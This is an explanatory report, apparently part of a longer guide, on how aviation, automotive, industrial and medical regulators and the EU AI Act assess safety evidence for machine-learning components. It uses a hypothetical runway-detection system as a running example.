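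- If the company has described the operational design domain wrongly, what evidence is left?
- Who could have noticed a mistake in the labelling instructions without having helped to write them?
- How bad could the detector be without contradicting the process evidence, and how likely would a detector that bad be to pass the test?
- For each known weakness in the process, what did the company do about that weakness in particular?
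- Which changes to the detector, the aircraft or the routes would require a new test, and who decides?
- What result in service would make the company withdraw the detector, and how many approaches would crews fly before the company saw it?
- Has anyone tried to show that the detector misses more than 1 runway in 1,000, and what was their best argument?

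## What aviation regulators ask for

The runway company cannot sell its detector for use in aircraft until an aviation authority approves it. In Europe that authority is EASA, and in the United States it is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Each authority accepts certain methods, called means of compliance, for showing that a product meets the rules. Both accept the same one for conventional software, but they have not yet agreed on one for learned components, partly because they disagree about how much the development process should count.

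### What DO-178C checks

For software, both accept the method in DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE issued in 2011. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes it as the primary document that the FAA, EASA and Transport Canada use to approve commercial aerospace software. Engineers first assess how severe the consequences would be if the software's function failed. That severity determines the design assurance level, which determines how many objectives the developers have to meet.

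| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit for the system, per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | None | 0 |

The limits in the third column come from guidance on large passenger aircraft, and the one for minor failures is only a rough reference. The limits apply to the whole system. For a cockpit display, engineers can estimate how often the screen, wiring and power supply break, and combine the figures. They assign the software a level instead of a failure rate, and treat meeting that level's objectives as sufficient. At level A, someone other than the developer must do the checking for 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with two at level D.

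The level depends on the worst effect a failure could have. A missing runway marking is probably a minor failure, because the display is only advisory. But a marking on a taxiway beside the runway could mislead the crew. If the company rates that as a major failure in its safety assessment, the detector has to meet level C. So the company's second claim, about false alarms, may matter more for approval than its claim about misses.

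A neural network can satisfy some of DO-178C's objectives without providing much assurance. *Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA* (Pham, 2023), by the FAA's chief scientific and technical adviser on AI, shows why with three nested loops of code that multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. Developers can use DO-178C to verify that this code carries out the network's arithmetic, but not that the weights make the network do its job.

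If the company accidentally loaded weights from a cat-recognition network of the same design, every line of code would still trace to a requirement to carry out the calculation, and processing a single photograph would still execute every line. Only tests of the detector's output would reveal the mistake.

According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024), the code can be traced back to the weights but no further. The weights take the place of the lowest-level requirements, but no engineer derived them from the requirements above.

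Structural coverage is no more useful here. Cofer (2023) points out that it cannot reveal missing requirements or gaps in the training data.

### Goals for the product

The FAA and the US space agency NASA have been exploring an alternative, in which a developer argues that the product has three Overarching Properties:

- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete. The runway company would have to settle here whether the "near end" of a runway means the start of the pavement or the start of the landing area.
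- **Correctness:** the product does what the description requires in the conditions it can be expected to meet. The detector's miss rate belongs here.
- **Innocuity:** anything else the product does has no unacceptable effect. The company would have to consider markings on motorways, and what the detector displays if a crew leaves it on after dark.

The developer chooses the evidence for each property, and the argument has to be more rigorous where the risk is greater. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Engineers can search an ordinary program for code that no requirement explains and remove it, but they can't search a detector's weights for the ones that would make it mark a motorway. Pham's 2023 research plan relied on calculations for the first two properties and run-time monitoring for innocuity.

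*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. A network uses images from cameras on the nose and both wings to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and the autopilot steers. The researchers had already worked through a level D example, and they assumed level A this time to make the exercise harder.

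Paul and colleagues argue that the case for a system like this has to connect the model's accuracy, robustness and data to particular hazards for the aircraft, because analysing the model in isolation is not enough. Although the goals are set for the product, the argument also relies on evidence about development and training. The FAA sponsored the study but has not adopted it as policy, and Paul and colleagues say the approach needs more work. Because the system is hypothetical, the study can show what a level A argument would look like, but not whether anyone could gather the evidence for it.

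### What is binding in Europe

EASA began with general guidance and planned to approve products later. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer call this a top-down approach and contrast it with the FAA's bottom-up one. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they write as applicants who would have to satisfy both authorities.

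| EASA document | Date | What it covers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | AI that assists people or works alongside them | Published guidance, not binding |
| First rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | General requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Adds advanced automation and further AI techniques | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 |
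| Second rule proposal | Planned for 2026 | Applies the general requirements to each area of aviation | Still to come in September 2026 |

None of these documents is binding law. EASA based its rulemaking on Issue 02, so that paper is the best available guide to what the rules will require. The rulemaking consists of a general framework that responds to the EU AI Act, a set of accepted means of compliance with guidance, and changes to the rules for each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not published its responses to the comments on the first proposal by September. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026.

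Guidance can still affect an individual product, because until the rules are ready, EASA can set special conditions for one applicant based on the concept paper's objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already done this for the first applications from several manufacturers.

They also report that EASA initially excludes learned components at levels A and B and accepts only offline supervised learning, in which developers train the model on labelled examples and freeze it before installation. EASA also does not lower the level merely because the network is one part of a larger system, so the runway company could not ask for an easier level on the grounds that its network is a small part of the cockpit display.

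Proposed Issue 03, which is still a draft, also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules (EASA, 2026). It also explores what EASA calls Level 3 systems, which operate with the human user somewhere else or not involved at all. EASA would probably put the runway detector in Level 1, for AI that assists people. These levels describe how people and the system divide the work. Design assurance levels reflect the harm a failure could do, so a Level 1 display could still need a strict design assurance level if a wrong marking were dangerous enough.

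EASA examines development because a model's behaviour comes from its data and training. Its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators states that the behaviour cannot be separated from them (EASA, 2026). But EASA also wants robustness tests, measured performance on independent data and monitoring in service. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the frozen model that will be used in flight.

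EASA's paper applies similar reasoning to AI tools. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does if they rely on that output unchecked in safety-related work. Suppose the runway company uses an AI program to draw the first version of every label. If independent annotators check each label against surveyed runway positions, the company may not have to prove much about the program, but it probably will if they check only one label in ten.

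Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to grant its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. It is unclear whether EASA granted any. EASA's September 2026 paper describes guidance, proposed rules and research, but mentions no approved product. An approval could still exist, since the paper is not a register of certificates, but a named example would have been useful to the regulators the paper addressed.

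### The FAA's project-by-project route

The FAA has proposed no comparable set of AI rules. Its existing regulations require equipment to perform its intended function and require the designer to reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA says it expects these regulations to be adequate for models that stay fixed after training. But applicants lack an agreed way to show that a trained model complies.

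The FAA handles machine-learning components project by project, through issue papers. An applicant describes a project, and the two sides identify where the usual methods do not fit and record what evidence the FAA will accept instead. After several similar projects, the FAA can turn the results into general policy. It encourages companies to begin with less critical functions, and with small drones or experimental aircraft, where society tolerates more risk than on passenger flights.

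This lets the FAA match the evidence to the product, but it leaves a new applicant with little guidance. The roadmap scheduled papers on particular uses of AI for early 2026, but gave no date for advisory circulars, which would set out an accepted method for all applicants. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on any subject, though it would not show completed policies.

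Retraining is difficult under this system because, although the FAA allows a company to collect data in service and train a new version, each version must go through safety assurance. Aviation has no established equivalent of the change control plans that the FDA approves for medical devices. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) describes an industry panel at which Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation suggested that periodic updates without full recertification could improve safety, but said that regulators and industry still had to define how this would work. A company that wants to retrain its runway detector every month should agree with the authority on how updates will be handled before it designs its update process.

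### The Collins cruise-level network

The best-documented case under the FAA's approach is Recommended Cruise Level, a Collins Aerospace function that suggests a good altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm could already calculate this altitude but needed a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network.

Collins chose the function because little could go wrong. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the safety assessment assigned it level D. Kyle Ford of Collins told the panel that the function added no new capability and that the goal was to test the certification path. The work with the FAA took more than a year.

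Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the steps. Collins first sent the FAA a white paper with three groups of evidence:

1. **Design and use:** the network's structure, its purpose and its operational design domain.
2. **Data and training:** where the data came from, how Collins selected and prepared them, and which training tools and settings it used.
3. **Verification:** test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

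The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. The FAA did not relax any requirements on the grounds that the network was only one part of the software.

The case shows that the FAA will accept a neural network under existing rules, and that it considered process evidence as well as test results. But the precedent covers an easy kind of problem, because Collins had an algorithm that gave the right answer for any input and could therefore generate as many test cases as it wanted without human labels. If a company compared such a network with its algorithm in 3 million random flight conditions and found no unacceptable difference, then by the zero-failure rule the failure rate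 would be at most about 1 in a million for conditions drawn the same way.

The runway company has no such algorithm for photographs, so it needs labelled recordings of real approaches. The FAA's roadmap treats image recognition, perception of the surroundings and fast substitutes for calculations as separate cases to study. The company can therefore use the Collins agreement as a model for organising its application, but the agreement is little help with the evidence that is hardest to produce.

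### The draft joint standard

Industry and regulators have been trying since 2019 to write a common standard for learned components. The same text is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. If the European and American authorities both recognised it, a company could follow one method for both, as it can with DO-178C.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the drafting committee, the first issue covers models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems, but only up to level C or the equivalent. It excludes information security and human factors. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

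The standard would fit between the existing ones for whole systems and for software or hardware. For the runway detector, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The company carries out the usual safety assessment. If the result is level A or B, it cannot use the standard.
2. It defines a "machine learning constituent", which contains the network and the processing around it, such as the program that shrinks each photograph.
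3. It writes requirements for the constituent and checks that they are the right ones.
4. It collects and prepares data, trains the model, and verifies both the data and the model against the requirements.
5. Software engineers implement the model under DO-178C, and the company checks that it still performs as it did after training.

The second step helps robustness because a sound network can fail if another program distorts its input. The last step is necessary because checking each piece of software separately would not show whether the complete model still behaves as it did after training.

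The committee has repeatedly missed its schedule. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The committee had planned the worked examples for the second quarter of 2026 but now targets June 2027. Without them, the first users would have to decide for themselves what many of the objectives mean in practice.

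The delay matters to EASA, which hoped to use the standard in its rulemaking. The FAA's concern is about the content.

### The FAA's objection

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft's emphasis on development processes "rather than on the evaluation of the deployed artifact itself". In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six engineering characteristics that it wants applicants to address. Each applicant would turn these characteristics into requirements for its own system, then show that the deployed system meets them.

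| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the data used to build the model | Distance between the markings and the labelled runway edges |
| Behaviour | Output both inside and outside the operational design domain | Markings by day, at night and over motorways |
| Expected error | Statistical estimate of error when the model is in use | Misses per 1,000 new approaches |
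| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | The 95% confidence in the miss rate |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes | Movement of the marking as haze thickens |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs by the data | Approaches recorded in each combination of conditions |

Sensitivity is the closest of the six to robustness, but less sensitivity is not always better. If a picture 1,000 pixels wide covers 60° and the camera turns by 1°, the runway moves about 17 pixels and the marking should move with it, whereas haze should hardly move the marking. The company therefore needs a separate requirement for each kind of change. "Level of confidence" is also loosely defined and could mean either confidence in the measured miss rate, as in the table, or the confidence that the model reports for a single picture. The company should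 ask the FAA which one it wants.

Data completeness is evidence about the development process, because a worse detector trained on the same images would have equally complete data. Even the FAA's list for judging the finished model therefore includes an item about how the developers made it.

The FAA's published roadmap supports the committee's work and does not make this objection to the draft, though it also proposes a separate industry standard for validating some models as black boxes, from their inputs and outputs alone. The closest statement to the objection from inside the FAA is in a set of slides, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (Pham, 2025). Pham argues that a component's requirements come from the system around it and do not depend on how developers choose to build it, and that verifying those requirements should not depend on that choice either.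 The slides offer an engineering perspective and are not formal policy.

Pham drew the same distinction in 2023. A diagram of the "FAA approach" separates the developer's side from the regulator's side, but the diagram of the "EASA approach" does not.

US industry has made similar arguments. Ford said that Collins verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever the method behind it. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* goes further by asking authorities to judge AI by its role in the system instead of regulating the model. The FAA's six characteristics still require evidence about the model.

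The drafting committee denies that it has neglected performance. It calls its approach "performance-based" because, it says, safety in machine learning amounts to performance at set thresholds with an accepted level of error. It also says that its objectives control the development process. Both descriptions fit the draft, which requires developers to verify the trained model but also has much to say about requirements, data and design. The committee adds that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. For a detector that is allowed to miss 1 runway in 1,000, "correct" can only mean that it stays within that limit.

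### How much the difference matters

If the runway company's annotators marked the start of the pavement instead of the landing area, measurements of precision and expected error would not reveal the mistake. EASA's requirement to check labels gives the company a better chance of finding it. An FAA reviewer could also find it, but only by asking whether the labels reflect what pilots need.

If an unlucky random seed produced a detector that performs poorly in haze, the development records would not show it. Measurements of sensitivity and expected error could reveal the weakness, as could the robustness tests that EASA requires. Neither authority would have to rely on the records alone, so their requirements differ less than the labels "process" and "product" suggest.

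NASA researcher Neogi presented *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (2024) at an FAA meeting. Neogi expects more rigorous processes to produce better components, but does not think this link can be the only evidence. Testing alone is not enough either, because nobody knows what full test coverage means for a learned component.

The dispute would matter more at levels A and B, where the permitted failure rates are too low to measure. If 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, one year without a failure is about enough to support the usual limit for a major failure, but the limit for a hazardous failure would take 100 years. These limits apply to whole systems, so a good backup could reduce the reliability the network itself needs. Even so, Pham's principle is much easier to apply at level C than at level B, because testing can still check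 the result at level C.

Process evidence has not filled that gap for learned components. EASA initially excludes levels A and B, the joint draft covers nothing more critical than level C, and the FAA is starting with level D functions like Collins's. The roadmap suggested in 2024 that shared methods for highly critical systems might be possible in three to five years with focused research. Until then, the two authorities disagree mostly about components for which product evidence is feasible.

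### Applying to both authorities

Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this difference may still force companies to certify the same product twice, which could make learned components uneconomic. They recommend joint pilot projects and greater use of the existing US–EU agreement on recognising each other's safety findings. *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024) also lists mutual acceptance of design approvals as a goal.

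In the meantime, the runway company can prepare most of its evidence once for both regulators by organising its measurements under the FAA's six characteristics and linking each one to the relevant EASA objective. The 2,995 test approaches, for example, would support both the FAA's expected error and EASA's demand for performance on independent data. The development records would go mainly to EASA, although the Collins case suggests that the FAA will also want to see how the company trained the model.

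Even if the company applies to the FAA first, it should from the start keep the records that EASA expects, because it may be unable to reconstruct them later.

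## What other sectors and EU law ask for

Regulators and standards committees for cars, industrial plants and medical devices have also had to decide how much a developer's process should count, as has the European Union in its AI Act. Many of the documents below come from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. Their standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but customers and courts often expect companies to follow them.

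| Regime | Process | Product | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262: faults in car electronics | Methods for each risk level | Tests against requirements; limits on random hardware failures | Independent reviewers, who may work for the same company | Voluntary, in use since 2011 |
| ISO 21448: car hazards without a fault | A search for situations that trigger hazards | Evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable | The company, often with outside assessors | Voluntary, published in 2022 |
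| ISO/PAS 8800: AI in cars | A safety lifecycle that includes the data | Tests and analyses that support a project's own argument | The company, often with outside assessors | Voluntary, published in December 2024 |
| UL 4600: autonomous products | A safety case that covers development and safety culture | Evidence for each claim, and indicators to watch in service | An independent assessor | Voluntary, first published in 2020 |
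| UN Regulation 185: automated driving | An audited safety management system | Safety case, tests and in-service reports | National approval authorities | Not yet in force |
| IEC 61508: industrial safety systems | Methods for each integrity level | Limits on the probability of failure | An independent person, department or organisation | Voluntary, in use |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440: AI in safety systems | Additions to existing safety lifecycles | Properties chosen for each application | As in the standard they supplement | TR 5469 is information only; TS 22440 is a draft |
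| Pre-Cert: US medical software | An appraisal of the whole company | A shortened review of each product | The FDA | Ended in September 2022 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Risk and quality management | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice: the most capable general-purpose models | A company safety framework | Model evaluations | The EU's AI Office | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |

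### Management-based and performance-based rules

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a company's work into planning, acting and producing an output. A management-based rule targets planning by requiring the company to analyse its own risks and write a plan to control them. A rule that every chimney must have a certain filter targets acting. A performance-based rule targets the output, for instance by limiting how much of a pollutant may leave a chimney.

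Management-based rules mostly produce evidence about the development process, while performance-based rules mostly produce evidence about the finished product. However, a company's plan under a management-based rule can also commit it to testing its product, with tests and pass marks it chooses itself.

Coglianese and Lazer favour performance-based rules where the regulator can measure the output well at a reasonable cost. If it can't, but the companies are much alike, it can find one good method and prescribe it to all of them. Management-based rules suit the remaining cases, such as food safety, where outputs are hard to measure and companies differ. An inspector can't test every pie for bacteria, and a pie factory works differently from a fish cannery. Each company therefore has to find the steps where contamination could happen, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record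 whether it kept to them.

A regulator setting a performance-based rule needs a measure that reflects the real harm, a threshold, and a test that companies can't game. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the laboratory emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Developers can also fit a product to a test without meaning to cheat. If an aviation authority examined every runway detector on the same 2,995 recorded approaches, developers would gradually tune their models to those recordings, so the authority would have to keep collecting new ones.

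New Zealand's building code of the early 1990s required buildings to keep water out but let builders choose how. Inspectors had no reliable way to check a new design in advance, and thousands of homes leaked.

A regulator enforcing a management-based rule needs inspectors who can tell a serious risk analysis from a copied one, and a legal right to see internal records. The main objection to such rules is that a company can write an excellent plan without becoming any safer. Bennear (2007) offers some evidence on this from a study of about 31,000 American factories at a time when 14 states had begun to require pollution-prevention plans. Factories in those states cut their toxic releases more than other factories did, but the advantage lasted only about six years. The factories also reported their own figures, and chemical releases are easier to measure than the safety of software.

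Coglianese and Crum apply the theory to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025). They argue that AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for fixed rules, so regulators should rely mainly on management-based ones. This is convincing for AI as a whole, but less so for one well-defined task such as finding runways, where one can count the misses.

### ISO 26262 and the methods that no longer fit

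ISO 26262 covers hazards that faults in a car's electronics or software could cause. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver could still prevent the harm. The ratings run from A to D, with D the most dangerous, and determine which methods the standard recommends. For example, at levels C and D the standard highly recommends that software reduce its functions gradually after an error, and at level D it also highly recommends an independent parallel channel.

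The standard treats hardware and software differently, much as aviation does. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) explains that engineers check the probability of random hardware failures against a maximum, but rely on prescribed methods to avoid design mistakes, including software bugs. A trained model's errors fit neither group well, because they don't come from worn-out parts and careful development does not remove them all.

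Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reviewed the 75 software techniques in the standard's first edition. They assumed that engineers would use machine learning only inside individual software units, connected by conventional code. Of the 75 techniques, 34 apply to units, and about 40% of those do not apply to a learned component because they concern the text of a program. One, for example, forbids using the same variable name for several purposes.

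Other techniques carry over unchanged, mostly because they don't depend on what is inside the unit. Testers can try extreme input values on a neural network as they would on any program. They can also inject faults by breaking connections or changing weights at random. A few techniques need adapting. In a walk-through, for example, colleagues go through the code together, but nobody can read a network's weights that way. Salay and colleagues also found that the highly recommended techniques that carry over directly are mostly those for the lower risk levels, so the standard helps least where a failure would be most dangerous.

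The 40% figure counts all techniques equally, although they are not equally valuable. A rule about variable names probably prevents fewer accidents than a good test method. The figure measures how much of the usual process argument is missing, but not how much less safe the car would be.

Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should state the purpose of each technique and let developers choose how to achieve it. The naming rule exists to help people understand the code, so the standard could require any accepted way of making the software clearer, but this works only if one exists for neural networks. They also recommend conventional programming for any function that engineers can fully specify. For perception, they would accept partial specifications. If a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, for example, a simple program can reject taller detections.

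They would discourage "end-to-end" designs, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Such a design has no separate units to check, and retraining may change any structure that engineers find inside the network. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapts the software requirements of ISO 26262 one by one and proposes new ones to fill the gaps.

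### Hazards without a fault

A car can be dangerous even when every part works as designed. A camera may fail to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky, or a driver may trust a steering aid too much and stop watching the road. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which come from the limits of the intended function or from foreseeable misuse. It suits learned components better than ISO 26262 does, because they typically fail by giving a wrong answer when nothing in the system is broken.

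The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They look for the unknown ones by analysing the design and driving in varied conditions.

Nobody can count unknown hazards, but a rule from Good and Turing gives a rough idea of how many are left. Suppose a company logs everything that confuses its camera during 10,000 hours of driving, and 20 kinds of situation occur exactly once. Then

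rate of new kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once / hours driven = 20 / 10,000

The company should expect another new kind of surprise about every 500 hours. If it had seen nearly every kind many times, the rate would be much lower. The estimate applies only to similar roads and weather, and it does not measure how dangerous the next surprise will be.

### An argument for each project

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. According to its introduction, the committee found it impossible to set detailed requirements for either the process or the product, because uses of AI in cars vary so much and the technology changes so fast. Each project must therefore build its own assurance argument.

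The specification still requires developers to define a lifecycle for their data, look for gaps in the data that could make the car unsafe, and justify their confidence in their training software. They must give every test case a pass mark and look for unintended behaviour. If the model meets its requirements only in some conditions, they must tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the stop-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues used for AMLAS. Most of the steps are the same, so a company that has followed AMLAS has already done much of the work. One requirement is that the model must correctly report no stop sign in more than 99% of the frames that don't contain one. At ten frames a second, it could still falsely report a sign about every ten seconds, so the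 car needs several detections before it brakes.

Hawkins describes using DeepCert, a tool that provides both test results and proofs, to check robustness. The chosen model kept its required score up to a haze setting of 0.5. The team also wanted the model to spot signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. But the haze setting does not measure visibility distance, so the team would still have to find out how well people see signs in similar haze.

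UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, relies even more on the argument. It applies to autonomous products such as driverless cars and requires a safety case that addresses long lists of topics, from unusual road users to the company's safety culture. It sets no pass marks or test mileage and does not prescribe a single way to develop the software. An independent assessor judges the case.

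The manufacturer also has to choose indicators that would reveal a false claim. If the case depends on the car rarely losing track of pedestrians, for example, the manufacturer should count how often it does. This addresses the common failure to go back and check safety cases. But a manufacturer may still choose undemanding thresholds, and an assessor may accept them.

### The UN rules on automated driving

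On 24 June 2026, a UN forum for vehicle regulation approved two parallel sets of rules for self-driving cars. UN Regulation 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States and Canada, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, describe four main kinds of evidence:

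- **Safety management:** auditors examine how the manufacturer manages safety from design to the end of the vehicle's life. This also affects suppliers and software developers.
- **Safety case:** the manufacturer argues that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- **Tests:** the case draws on simulation, closed tracks and real roads. UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible.
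- **Reports from service:** the manufacturer reports critical events promptly, follows up within 30 days where required, and submits safety data every year.

The rules also assume that the driving software does not keep learning in the car, so the version the authority approves stays in use until the next controlled update.

Lawyers disagree about what to call this approach. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, calls it performance-based, while Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts it with rules that state performance metrics. The comparison with a careful driver is a performance goal with no numerical target. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, a co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

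That choice makes sense because fatal crashes are so rare that no manufacturer could drive far enough before approval to measure their rate. The authority therefore has to judge the management system and the argument before it sees most of the crash data.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The other text becomes binding only when a country writes it into national law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China is preparing a more detailed national rule. The US road safety agency is consulting until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety management.

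### Industrial safety systems

IEC 61508 is the general standard on which ISO 26262 and several others are based. It covers electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as one that closes a valve when a tank overfills. Engineers assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels, based on how much risk it has to remove. The limits below apply to functions needed no more than once a year. The last column uses the zero-failure rule to show how many successful tests would support each level's least demanding limit with 95% confidence.

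| Level | Permitted probability of failure when needed | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A laboratory could run the tests for the lower levels if it can imitate real emergencies. But passing them is not enough to satisfy the standard, which, much like ISO 26262, also recommends software methods for each level. The methods in both standards were written for code, so developers have trouble applying them to neural networks.

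ISO and IEC addressed this in a technical report, TR 5469. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), notes that some safety standards forbid AI outright. The report sorts uses of AI along two lines. The first is the usage level, which describes how the AI could affect safety:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a gas plant |
|---|---|---|
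| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety system | Decides when to close the emergency valve |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but cannot make its decisions | Diagnoses a worn sensor |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | Suggests settings for the valve controller |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Changes how often the plant needs an emergency shutdown |
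| D | Cannot affect the safety function | Predicts gas sales on a separate computer |

The second is the technology class. Developers can build and review Class I technology entirely with existing safety standards, Class II only partly, and Class III not at all.

Developers can easily choose a usage level that is too lenient. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a model that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the danger. A separate conventional system shuts the plant down in an emergency. The designers chose level D because the model is not part of that system. But if the model wrongly predicts that the gas will disperse, operators may wait, and the plant will need its emergency shutdown more often. TR 5469 gives this kind of change as an example of level C. The runway company could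 make the same mistake by assuming that an advisory display has no effect on safety.

TR 5469 is only informative, so nobody can comply with it, but its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Engineers will use it together with existing standards such as IEC 61508. It was still a committee draft in October 2026, so companies cannot yet rely on its wording.

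### The FDA's attempt to certify companies

The FDA reviews most moderate- and high-risk medical devices before sale and inspects their makers' quality systems. In 2017 it began Pre-Cert, a pilot of a different approach for software. The agency would assess a company's culture and working methods, shorten its reviews of that company's products, and monitor how the products performed in use. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Roche and Verily.

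The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes two tests of the Pre-Cert approach. In the first, staff replaced some of the software documents in old applications with a summary of an appraisal. Reviewers could work with either a brief statement that the company was certified or a full report, but summaries of medium length left them with more questions than answers. In the second, staff compared new applications with mock versions based on the Pre-Cert approach. This test produced little evidence because there were few suitable devices.

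The appraisals covered 12 areas, such as leadership, risk management and testing. The agency also collected 250 measures that software companies use, in categories such as complaints, defects and withdrawn releases. It learned more from seeing how companies used such measures than from reading their written procedures. For example, if a procedure requires engineers to investigate every complaint, the measures show how many they investigated and what they changed. But the early appraisals had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support decisions about products.

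The FDA concluded that an appraisal could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for every moderate-risk device, and that these reviews were especially valuable for new or riskier devices. It was also not ready to say which low-risk devices could go without a review. But it thought appraisals could remove repeated paperwork and let reviewers focus on clinical performance and cybersecurity. The diabetic eye disease models from D'Amour and colleagues show why clinical performance needs its own review, because no appraisal of the team could have identified the copy that did worst on an unfamiliar camera.

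The pilot ended mainly for legal reasons. The agency had to use an existing approval route, so any special conditions it set for a participant's device would also have applied to similar devices from other companies. It could not demand extra information from participants, and US paperwork law made it hard to enrol more than nine. It concluded that the full scheme would need a new law from Congress. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* reports that one expert had warned of this early on.

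The pilot did not show whether judging companies works. The agency assumed that rigorous processes lead to safe products, and it could not test that assumption because it had no comparison group of weaker companies. It has since made updates easier through predetermined change control plans, which still require a test of each new version.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure. A company that sells a system like this must manage risks throughout its life and test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance (Article 9). The company must also have a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data and incident reporting (Article 17).

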